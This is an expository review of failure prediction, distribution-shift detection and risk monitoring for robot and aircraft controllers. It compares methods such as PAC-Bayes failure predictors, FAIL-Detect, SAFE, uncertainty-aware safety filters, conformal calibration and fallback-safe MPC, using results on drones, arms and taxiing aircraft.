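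The experiments support the central claim that the method ignores harmless shifts, and the wind flights show that it can detect harm that the policy's input does not reveal. However, it often failed to detect small shifts and missed narrower gaps altogether. Farid and colleagues suggest basing future detectors on *predicted* costs, so that a robot could raise an alarm without having to fail first.

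## Predicting harm before the cost is seen

A test on observed costs can detect harm only after some of it has happened. A failure predictor instead uses the robot's observations during each rollout to estimate whether the rollout will fail, so that the robot can stop in time.

Predictions can also help an operator estimate the average cost over many rollouts when they can measure the cost of only a few. A risk monitor can predict the costs that weren't measured. This saves measurements but does not prevent failures, because the robot still has to complete the rollouts.

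### Learning to predict failures

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained failure predictors for a drone and a robot arm. They ran fixed policies in thousands of simulated environments, recorded what the robot observed, and labelled each rollout as a success or a failure. They then trained a neural network to predict the label from recent observations, which requires no information about how the policy works.

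At each step $t$, the predictor outputs $\hat{y}_t = 1$ if it expects a failure and 0 otherwise. The label $y$ is 1 if the rollout fails, at time $T_{\text{fail}}$, and 0 if it succeeds. The researchers count one error per rollout at most:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{1}\left[\max_{t<T_{\text{fail}}} \hat{y}_t \neq y\right]$$

A successful rollout counts as a false alarm if it triggers even one alarm, and a crash counts as a missed detection if the first alarm comes after it. This standard is strict because the drone's predictor receives 20 depth images per second and so has 100 chances to raise a false alarm in a five-second flight.

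Counting whole rollouts also allows PAC-Bayes theory to bound the predictor's expected error, much as it bounds a policy's expected cost. This works because rollouts in independently drawn environments are independent of one another, unlike images from the same flight.

When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low error rate without being useful. Farid and colleagues give an example in which a rollout fails if the sum of two random numbers is at least 1. Each number is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the predictor observes only one of them. Failures occur 12.5 percent of the time, but success is the more likely outcome whatever the predictor observes. The predictor with the lowest error rate, 12.5 percent, therefore never raises an alarm and misses every failure.

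To avoid this, the researchers weight the two kinds of error separately:

$$(1-\lambda)\,P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{failure}) + \lambda\,P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{success})$$

A small $\lambda$ gives more weight to missed detections. Setting it to 0 gives a bound on the missed detection rate alone, and setting it to 1 gives a bound on the false alarm rate. The cost-based tests have no comparable guarantee against missed detections. However, the bound on missed detections is only useful if the training data contain enough failures. A policy that fails once in 1,000 rollouts produces only about ten failures in 10,000 environments. The researchers list such reliable policies as a limitation of their approach.

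#### Results on the drone and the arm

The drone needs about half a second to stop, so its predictor has to flag a collision at least ten images in advance. The researchers tested the drone among randomly placed obstacles and in a harder setting where some obstacles were hidden behind others. The arm had to pick up one of three mugs using a camera on its wrist. A grasp failed if the arm did not lift the mug or pressed on it with more than 20 newtons of force. The researchers tested three versions of the arm's policy, saved at different stages of training.

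| Task | Policy's failure rate in simulation | Bound on the predictor's error rate | Error rate in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 in 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 in 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 in 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 in 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 in 30 |

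A predictor that never raised an alarm would be wrong every time the policy failed, which is 12.4 percent of the time for the best arm policy. The trained predictor roughly halved that error rate.

When the predictor stopped the real drone, the researchers repeated the flight without the predictor to see whether the drone would have crashed. It would have crashed in 11 of the 30 flights, and the predictor raised an alarm in time in all 11. With so few crashes, however, the true missed detection rate could plausibly be as high as about 24 percent. The predictor also stopped three of the 19 flights that would have been safe.

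With the middle arm policy, the error rate on the real robot was 13.3 percent, slightly above the bound. Farid and colleagues suggest that this could be due to the small number of trials or to differences between real and simulated camera images.

#### When the predictor is out of distribution

The guarantee assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. The predictor is itself a neural network that receives images, so a shift that makes the policy fail can also make the predictions wrong.

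The inequality for total variation distance also applies here, because the predictor's error for each rollout is 0 or 1. Its error rate can therefore rise by at most the distance between the two distributions of environments. In the earlier example of a site with more narrow gaps, this distance was 0.45, so a bound of 12.8 percent would loosen to 57.8 percent. With a distance of 1, there would be no useful bound.

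For example, if a gust pushes the drone towards a wall, a predictor trained in still air may recognise the danger with less than half a second left to stop. Farid and colleagues leave prediction in out-of-distribution environments to future work.

Predicting failure is also different from detecting distribution shift. Policies sometimes fail in their training environments, so a correct alarm about one rollout does not imply that expected task performance has dropped.

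### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Many recent robot policies learn by copying human demonstrations, a method called imitation learning. The demonstrations are mostly successful, and there is often no reward function. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. They treat a failure as a departure from what the robot observes in those runs.

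They compared several scores, and their own, called logpZO, was the most consistent. Its input $O$ combines image features from the policy's network with the robot's state, such as the position of its joints. A second network $f$ learns to turn these observations into random noise from a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared length of the resulting vector:

$$Z = O + f(O), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert Z \rVert^2$$

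In one simulated task, $O$ contains 274 numbers. If $f$ worked perfectly, ordinary observations would have an average score of 274, and a much higher score would indicate an unusual observation. The score is similar to the likelihood under a normalizing flow, but it leaves out the determinant that corrects for stretching, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. The score is therefore a transformation of the noise vector's density, not the observation's.

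#### Conformal calibration

FAIL-Detect sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a method that turns almost any score into an alarm with a known false alarm rate. In a simple version, an operator takes the highest score from each of 99 successful rollouts and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful rollout comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent.

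Here, conformal prediction controls false alarms per rollout, whereas Richter and Roy's 99th-percentile threshold controlled them per image. Conformal prediction does not limit missed detections, so even a score unrelated to failure would meet the 5 percent limit on false alarms.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration rollouts, the true false alarm rate of a given threshold varies around 5 percent with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Farid and colleagues object to conformal failure predictors for this reason. In their example, many individual predictors violated the promised level even though the average met it. The PAC-Bayes guarantee instead holds with high probability for the designer's actual training set.

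Xu and colleagues use a version of conformal prediction with a threshold that changes during the rollout, since a score that is normal while the robot grasps an object may be unusual while it reaches for one. They calculate the average score at each step from one group of successful rollouts, then use a second group to decide how far above this average to set the threshold.

#### Results and false alarms

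The simulated tasks included placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. To create a shift, Xu and colleagues moved the camera up by 10 cm during the rollout. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Guessing gives 50 percent. The best-performing score in each setting averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on real robots. These averages somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because the operator would have to choose a score before knowing which works best.

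They also allow many false alarms. If a policy fails in 10 percent of rollouts, a detector that correctly identifies 76 percent of failures and 76 percent of successes raises almost three false alarms for every correct one.

In simulation, the logpZO score ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for STAC, an earlier method that generates 256 possible action sequences at each step and checks whether they agree with those from the previous step.

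Some alarms came only once the failure was visible. For example, the score rose above the threshold when the nut slipped from the gripper, or when the arms dropped the hammer. Such an alarm may be early enough to call a human, but an equivalent alarm for a drone might come at the moment of collision.

In the tests on real robots, harmless and harmful changes occurred together. One task was to wipe up a spill with a towel. The training data contained only white and grey towels, and the researchers tested the policies with a green one. One policy's success rate fell from 82 to 52 percent, so the new colour was harmful on average, but more than half of the rollouts still succeeded. When the researchers calibrated the detectors only on familiar conditions, most became less accurate on the real robots' unfamiliar conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout.

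Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, so perhaps they should count as failures. That is reasonable if the operator cares about speed and smoothness, but then they should be labeled as failures. Xu and colleagues also tried calibrating the detectors on successful rollouts from each new setting. This reduces false alarms, but the operator first has to run the policy under the new conditions and identify the successes.

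### Detecting failures in unfamiliar tasks

False alarms about unfamiliar conditions are a bigger problem for a vision-language-action model, a policy that follows written instructions such as "put the cup on the plate". Its users will often give it new tasks, and it may perform some of them well. *SAFE* (2025) therefore trains one failure detector on many tasks and tests it on others.

The detector uses features from the last layer of the policy's network, taken before the network converts them into actions. Its training data are successful and failed rollouts, each with a single label for the outcome, so nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began. In the simpler version, a small network $g$ converts the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up:

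$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps each term between 0 and 1. Training pushes the total up for failed rollouts and down for successful ones. A second version uses a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step.

The researchers compared the detectors with several density-like scores on the same features, which they adapted to use failed rollouts too. For example, the Mahalanobis score became the distance from the successful rollouts minus the distance from the failed ones. This difference resembles the likelihood ratio described earlier, with failures in place of OOD data, so the results do not show how well ordinary density-based detectors would work.

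The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing failed from successful rollouts. The averages cover four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. The last two columns show the combination that uses SimplerEnv, a benchmark that imitates real robot scenes.

| Score | Average, familiar tasks | Average, new tasks | SimplerEnv, familiar tasks | SimplerEnv, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned detector, simpler version | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
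| Learned detector, recurrent version | 0.823 | 0.770 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Cosine distance to nearest neighbours | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.902 | 0.713 |
| logpZO | 0.797 | 0.710 | 0.888 | 0.747 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.884 | 0.528 |

On familiar tasks, the density-like scores were almost as good as the learned detectors. On new tasks in SimplerEnv, the Mahalanobis score was well below the learned detectors and barely better than guessing. But for one policy on the other benchmark, LIBERO-10, the nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.846 on new tasks, about the same as the better of the two learned detectors, which reached 0.845.

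*SAFE* also corrects for differences in rollout length, which could have made every detector look better. In LIBERO-10, a rollout ends when the robot succeeds, but a failed rollout continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate successes from failures perfectly. To prevent this, *SAFE* compares all rollouts of a task after the same number of steps, which is the length of the shortest rollout.

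The results on a real robot arm were much weaker. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. No method had an AUROC above 0.64 on those three. The researchers suspect that the failures were too varied to share a recognisable pattern in the policy's features.

Conformal calibration also had trouble with new tasks. The researchers set the thresholds using successful rollouts of familiar tasks. On new tasks, the learned detectors stayed close to the intended false alarm rate in two of five sets of experiments and exceeded it in the other three. The guarantee on the false alarm rate does not cover new tasks, because their successful rollouts may have a different distribution of scores.

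### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A robot can also predict the consequences of an action before taking it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model, which is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how actions will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled examples identifies which latent states are failures.

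A safety filter built on this model predicts whether the robot could still avoid failure if it chose the best available actions from then on. If the robot could not, or could only barely do so, the filter replaces the policy's action with a safer one. However, the world model may predict a safe outcome for an action absent from its training data. In one example, a simulated car drives into an unfamiliar region, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear somewhere safe.

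Seo and colleagues therefore treat very uncertain predictions as failures. They train $K$ additional networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a probability distribution $p_k$, and calculate

$$u = H\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

where $H$ is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Suppose two networks predict whether a tower of blocks will fall. If both give a probability of 50 percent, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If one is certain that the tower will fall and the other is certain that it will stand, $u$ is about 0.69. The score thus measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out randomness.

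Conformal prediction sets the threshold for $u$ from trajectories not used for training. Its guarantee limits how often the filter treats familiar movements as unfamiliar, but not how often the robot fails.

In a test with the simulated car, all 1,000 training trajectories stayed out of the unsafe region. With this uncertainty score, the filter identified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones. A density model of the latent state and action did almost as well, identifying 87 percent of unsafe states and 98 percent of safe ones. A density model of the latent state alone identified only 56 percent of unsafe states. The world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar latent states, so a detector that uses only the predicted state may miss them.

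In the next, harder test, a simulated arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three without letting the top one fall off. The 3,000 training trajectories included safe and unsafe behaviour.

| Safety filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
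| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Epistemic uncertainty gave the highest success rate. Total uncertainty, which also includes randomness, led to slightly fewer failures, but partly because it prevented the robot from finishing. The failure rate alone would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a filter.

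The researchers also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. The training data contained 720 trajectories, including 90 failures. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse, the filter that used epistemic uncertainty prevented more collapses than the one that relied only on labelled failures.

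This method protects a robot from straying into unfamiliar situations through its own actions, but not necessarily from changes in the environment. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it runs. They also warn that the world model can be wrong about familiar situations, where $u$ would be low despite the error.

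### Why density-like scores can predict failure

These results differ from those of the drone experiments, where unusual inputs were often harmless, largely because different data define "usual". FAIL-Detect learns from successful demonstrations, in which the robot rarely drops anything, so a dropped nut is both unusual and a failure. If the training data had included many dropped nuts, as data for a policy trained by trial and error might, the same observation would have been ordinary.

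The car experiment has the same connection by design, because every unsafe state lies outside the training data. In the block task, the training data also contained failures, and the density score was less useful.

Test conditions also affect how well these scores predict mistakes. When a robot repeats one task in one laboratory, the lighting, objects and instructions hardly change, so most of the unusual observations come from the robot's own mistakes. A new towel or a new task adds unusual observations unrelated to mistakes, and the false alarms return.

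Density-like scores are thus a reasonable choice when the training data contain only good performance and conditions stay much the same. To check whether a score still works after a shift, a designer would need tests that include successful rollouts under changed conditions. Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* both include such tests, and the scores performed worst on them.

### Monitoring risk over time

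A risk monitor is meant to raise an alarm when average performance has become unacceptably worse. In the statistical literature, "risk" means expected loss, which for a controller would be expected cost. The test by Podkopaev and Ramdas compares the source risk $R_0$, measured before deployment, with the running risk, the average over all periods since deployment began:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} R_i$$

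The test calculates an upper bound $U_0$ on the source risk and a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk, and it raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the rise in risk that the operator will accept. Suppose a robot failed in 100 of 1,000 rollouts before deployment. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on its failure rate of about 0.143, with a 2.5 percent chance of error. With a tolerance of 0.05, the alarm goes off once the lower bound on the failure rate after deployment exceeds 0.193.

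The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability, so the operator can check after every rollout. If the chance of error is $\delta_S$ for the upper bound and $\delta_T$ for the whole sequence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

This requires a wider margin. If the robot now fails in 30 percent of rollouts, an alarm requires a lower bound within 0.107 of the observed average. For a single check, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 161 rollouts, and a version valid at every check would require more.

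Shifts that do more damage should trigger alarms sooner. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats a harmful shift as a change at an unknown time, before which the model performs as it did on the source data. It shows that the expected detection delay depends inversely on how much the loss rises.

These tests use the true loss each time, so they require no assumption about how predictions relate to cost. But someone has to measure that loss, and it must lie within known limits. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed their test for predictive models and give accuracy and calibration as examples of what to monitor. The theory could apply to a robot's cost per rollout, but their examples do not show how long detection would take on a controller.

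#### Using a few measured outcomes

Measuring every outcome may require too much work. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. A second model, which can be inaccurate, predicts the labels, and the true labels correct its average error. In each period, the estimated risk is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{\ell}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - \eta\,\tilde{\ell}_i\right)$$

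Here $\ell_i$ is the loss computed with the true label, and $\tilde{\ell}_i$ is the loss computed with the predicted label. There are $n$ cases with true labels and $N$ without. The factor $\eta$ determines how much the estimate relies on predictions. If $\eta$ is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

Suppose a camera program judges whether a robot arm has picked up each object. It reports failures in 12 percent of 1,000 grasps. A person checks another 50 grasps, chosen at random, and finds ten failures, of which the program identified seven. In this sample the program reported a failure rate of 14 percent, 6 percentage points below the true rate of 20 percent. With $\eta = 1$, the corrected estimate for the 1,000 grasps is $0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18$.

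If the program raised no false alarms in those 50 grasps, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.035. An estimate from the 50 checked grasps alone would have a standard error of 0.057. Without the program, the person would have had to check about 130 grasps to get the standard error down to 0.035.

The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the predictions are, so the false alarm guarantee needs no assumption about their quality. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier, so the method uses data from earlier periods to choose $\eta$. The method does assume that the cases with true labels come from the same distribution as the others. If the person checked only grasps that looked suspicious, the correction would be wrong.

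*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* reports experiments on image classification, a language model whose answers another language model judges, and a telecommunications receiver, but not on a robot or another controller. For a robot, a failure detector could supply the predicted outcomes, and a person could check a random sample of rollouts. As long as the rollouts are independent, the guarantee would hold even where the detector's calibration fails, such as on new tasks. But if the detector becomes unreliable, the monitor has to rely more on the checked rollouts and will take longer to raise an alarm.

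#### Using no measured outcomes

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* describes two monitoring approaches that use no labels after deployment. The method of Amoukou and colleagues (2024) fills in the missing labels using the deployed model's own predictions, and its guarantee depends on assumptions about the model's calibration. Schirmer and colleagues (2025) make assumptions about the error rates of the model that supplies the labels. Label-free methods also tend to need many samples.

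A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. Its average confidence then gives an estimate of its error rate without labels. If the average is 85 percent, about 15 percent of the predictions are wrong. But calibration is hard to verify without labels after a shift, and it may not hold, since Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that classifiers were more overconfident on atypical inputs.

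Every method must make some assumption of this kind. The drone's flights in wind showed that task performance can differ greatly even when the images are the same. A monitor that receives only images needs another sensor, or at least a few measured outcomes, to tell such cases apart.

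## Choosing and combining detectors in a deployed system

When a detector raises an alarm, the operator can let the policy continue or trigger the fallback. The better choice depends on how likely a failure is and on what the failure and the fallback would cost. Let $F$ be the cost of a failure and $B$ the cost of the fallback, in the same unit. If the fallback reliably prevents the failure, it is worth triggering when

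$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \times F > B$$

If a crash is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary landing, a drone should land whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 5 percent. If landing prevents only half of the crashes, the drone should land only when that chance exceeds 10 percent.

### How harmless shifts affect the decision

Suppose an operator monitors 1,000 batches of rollouts, 10 under a harmful shift, 200 under a harmless shift and 790 under unchanged conditions. A batch under a harmful shift always fails unless the fallback prevents it, and the other batches never fail. A density-based detector and a decision-relevant detector each flag 90 percent of the harmful batches and 5 percent of the unchanged ones. The density-based detector also flags all of the harmless batches, while the decision-relevant detector flags 5 percent of them.

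| | Density-based | Decision-relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms under harmful shift | 9 | 9 |
| Alarms under harmless shift | 200 | 10 |
| Alarms under unchanged conditions | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| All alarms | 248.5 | 58.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3.6% | 15.4% |

If a failure is 20 times as bad as using the fallback, the operator should use the fallback in response to a detector's alarms only if more than 5 percent of them are correct. Only the decision-relevant detector meets that threshold. The threshold drops to 1 percent if a failure is 100 times as bad, and both detectors meet it.

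With a penalty of 1 for each fallback and 20 for each failure, the ten failures that occur without a detector total 200. Acting on every density-based alarm raises the total to 268.5, while acting on every decision-relevant alarm lowers it to 78.5. If the penalty for each failure is 100, the three totals are 1,000, 348.5 and 158.5.

Operators rarely know in advance how common harmful shifts are. If only 5 of the 1,000 batches were harmful, about 1.8 percent of the density-based alarms and 8.3 percent of the decision-relevant alarms would be correct.

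The example also assumes that both alarms come early enough to prevent the whole failure. A test on measured costs cannot prevent all of it, because some of the cost must occur before the test can detect it. When failures cost 100 times as much as the fallback, the density-based detector has the lower overall cost if more than about a fifth of the damage occurs before the decision-relevant alarm.

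### What each kind of detector needs

The detectors differ in the data they require and in how early they can raise an alarm.

| Detector | Data needed in use | Earliest alarm | Harm it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density model or atypicality score | One input | Before the action | Changes that no sensor records, and difficult but familiar conditions |
| Dynamics model | A state, an action and the next state | One step after the action | Failures under familiar dynamics |
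| Failure predictor | Observations from the current rollout | During the rollout | Failures unlike those it can recognise |
| Reward-sequence test | The reward at each step | Within an episode if the drop is large | Losses at steps with little weight |
| Cost-bound test | The costs of completed rollouts | After two or more rollouts | Increases that stay below the bound |

A robot without a cost signal can use only the first three, and they have to run quickly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) found that very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst-case time, which matters most for a robot moving at speed.

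Hodge, Paterson and Habli also recommend setting numerical requirements before development starts, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The requirement should state whether the detector has to find changes or harm. In the example, the density-based detector has a false alarm rate of 5 percent for detecting change, but about 24 percent for detecting harm.

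### Single decisions, episodes and the data lifecycle

Sinha and colleagues distinguish three timescales on which a robot must handle unfamiliar conditions: a single decision, an episode, and the data lifecycle, in which engineers collect data, retrain the system and redeploy it.

An alarm about a single decision has to come from the data available at that moment. A fast drone may be unable to avoid a collision if its vision network misses an obstacle in one image. Sinha and colleagues suggest using sensors other than those that feed the network, and checking its decision by another method. A robot arm could compare the grasp its policy chose with one calculated by a conventional program, and leave the object alone if they disagree.

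Errors tend to persist over an episode. Engineers train a vision network on images from many trips in mixed order, but a car may encounter only one kind of weather on a given trip. Suppose a network misses an obstacle in 10 percent of images. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five given images in a row is 1 in 100,000. If the misses all come from fog that lasts for whole trips, five in a row may be almost as likely as a single miss. A controller can often tolerate occasional errors, so an episode-level monitor should respond mainly to persistent ones.

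A robot can also reduce a shift by changing its own behaviour. If engineers collected their data on slow, cautious flights, flying aggressively takes a drone into conditions the data do not cover. Slowing down may therefore be enough after a weak alarm, and it disrupts the task less than landing.

Tests on cost and reward are most useful over the data lifecycle, when engineers have time to collect many rollouts. These tests can reveal gradual changes that hardly affect any single decision. Hodge and colleagues mention an agricultural robot whose surroundings change as the plants grow. A lighting failure in a warehouse, by contrast, requires an immediate response.

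### Making sure the fallback works

A fallback is of little use if the robot cannot carry it out. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes a controller that keeps a safe fallback available at all times. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first step before planning again.

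At each step, the controller makes two plans that start with the same action. The normal plan relies on a vision network to estimate the robot's state. The fallback plan reaches a safe state using only sensors that keep working when the vision network fails. If an alarm comes after the first action, the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road on which it could not safely land. The controller slowed the drone, kept it able to land on the near side, and crossed only once it had found a plan for landing on the far side. When a different controller looked for a fallback only after the vision system failed, the drone came down on the road.

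#### Calibrating the alarm on real faults

The controller tolerates errors in the vision network's estimates up to a fixed limit. A larger error counts as a fault, and the detector must raise an alarm no later than the first fault. The detector's score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same images as the vision network, so it measures how unusual an image is rather than the size of the vision network's error.

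To connect the two, the researchers used conformal prediction. They ran the system in the new conditions with the true state available, recorded the score at the first fault of each run, and set the threshold so that about a share $1-\delta$ of these scores exceeded it. If $K$ of the calibration runs contained a fault, the probability of missing a fault in a later run is at most

$$\delta + \frac{1}{K+1} + \text{TV}$$

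Here TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of states, estimates and scores at the first fault in calibration and in use. It is zero if the environments come from the same distribution and the deployed controller also collected the calibration data. Unlike COTD's calibration, this method uses real faults, which the designer has to collect. Limiting missed faults to 5 percent takes at least 20 calibration runs with a fault. These runs can be safe, because a supervisor program that knows the true state can trigger the fallback at the first fault.

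#### Results on a simulated aircraft

The main test used an aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. The researchers had trained the aircraft's vision network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. In a demonstration without the detector, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

The researchers used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, with random changes in weather and visibility. The fallback was to brake to a stop. With a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80 percent of the runs that triggered the fallback would otherwise have ended in failure. At that rate, stopping is worthwhile even if leaving the runway is only 1.25 times as bad as stopping.

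The false alarm rate was close to zero even with a permitted miss rate of 5 percent. However, an alarm counted as false only if no fault ever occurred. In up to a fifth of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have stayed on the runway without it. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge these unnecessary stops and suggest tuning future monitors to detect failures of the whole system. The stops are a problem because the method does not let the aircraft return to normal operation after an alarm.

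The score worked well here because heavy rain and snow badly affected this vision network. The guarantee does not limit false alarms about harmless changes, such as a new building beside the runway.

### Combining two detectors

An operator with two detectors can trigger the fallback when either raises an alarm or only when both do. In the example with 1,000 batches, suppose the two detectors' errors are independent within each of the three conditions. Requiring both alarms reduces fallbacks to about 20, of which 40 percent are justified, but misses 19 percent of the harmful batches. Acting on either alarm misses only 1 percent of the harmful batches but triggers about 287 fallbacks, of which 3.5 percent are justified.

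Requiring both alarms gives the lowest expected loss if a failure is less than about 43 times as bad as using the fallback. Between 43 and about 254 times, using the decision-relevant detector alone is best, and above that, acting on either alarm is best. Real detectors may not be independent, for example if both rely on the same camera.

### Three monitors for landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues ran three monitors one after another on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

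- The operating-domain monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which would come from other sensors.
- The OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects values that were extreme in the training data.
- The model-scope monitor looks for signs that the network has made an error. It compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections in training.

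The first two detectors can reject an image before the network processes it. The researchers tested every combination on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that did not appear in training. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of these images, under a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. The table gives the results as percentages of all images, and the last column can be calculated from the other two.

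| Monitors | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Operating domain and model scope | 7.4% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41 percent of the images. About 20 percent of images rejected at random would have been errors, and the operating-domain and OOD monitors did little better than that. Only the model-scope monitor, which uses information about the network itself, was clearly better.

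Dario and colleagues observe that the gain from running the monitors together is nearly the sum of their separate gains, and they take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the gains from random rejections would also nearly add up. When the OOD monitor was added to the other two, it rejected another 13 percent of the images. About 18 percent of these were errors, the same as the error rate among all the images the other two monitors had accepted.

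The OOD monitor was more useful on images that the researchers had degraded with noise, fog, blur or extra brightness. Under the strongest noise, the network got 82 percent of the images wrong. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, while the model-scope monitor caught about 6 percent of the errors. But the OOD monitor also rejected almost every image under the mildest noise, although the network was right about 68 percent of them.

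The researchers consider such rejections acceptable because degraded images are rare in practice, but they still conclude that the monitors reject too many correct results for use in a safety-critical system. The experiment also treats each image separately, so the figures do not measure how often a landing would fail or the pilot would have to abandon one.

#### Monitoring a network's internal features

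In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) identifies three things to monitor in use: a model's input, its output, and its internal representation of the situation. They argue that methods exist for monitoring the first two but that the third remains a gap.

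Their own monitor addresses the third. It works with a network that locates the corners of a runway in an image. They broke the network's internal features into 512 recurring patterns and labelled a pattern "contentful" if it appeared at similar rates in four image collections with different visual styles. They labelled a pattern "stylistic" if it was common in only some collections, as the colours of one set of satellite images were. The monitor accepts an image if it contains enough of the patterns that indicate a runway.

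The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 using only 34 of the 512 patterns. However, the test was artificial, because the images to accept showed a whole runway and the images to reject showed none of its four corners. In use, the harder problem is to notice a poor estimate when the runway is visible. The researchers note that an error of more than two pixels can make the aircraft's estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres, but they did not test whether the monitor detects such errors.

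The contentful patterns are also a weak indicator of accuracy. They accounted for 82 percent of the network's reliance on its features and 80 percent in a second network that the researchers trained from scratch, but the second network's average error was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

Valentin and colleagues call an input "out of model scope" if the network's features lack the patterns it needs, while Dario and colleagues use the term for inputs that the network gets wrong. An engineer who combines monitors from different papers should therefore check what each one was built to detect.

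### When an alarm about a harmless shift is useful

A harmless shift does not justify an emergency landing, but the operator may still need to know about it, partly because it can affect legal or regulatory approval. Developers of safety-critical systems write a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe under specified conditions. Hodge and colleagues point out that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, but that the safety case does not cover it if it falls outside those conditions.

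Suppose a car designed for American roads is imported to Britain. If the detector is meant to flag unfamiliar conditions, an alarm on the first day would be correct, even if the car never had an accident. A sensible response would be to restrict the car's use until engineers had tested it on British roads.

For this purpose, the ranking of the two detectors in the example reverses. The density-based detector finds 209 of the 210 shifted batches, and 84 percent of its alarms correctly signal a shift. The decision-relevant detector finds only 19 of them, and 32 percent of its alarms correctly signal a shift.

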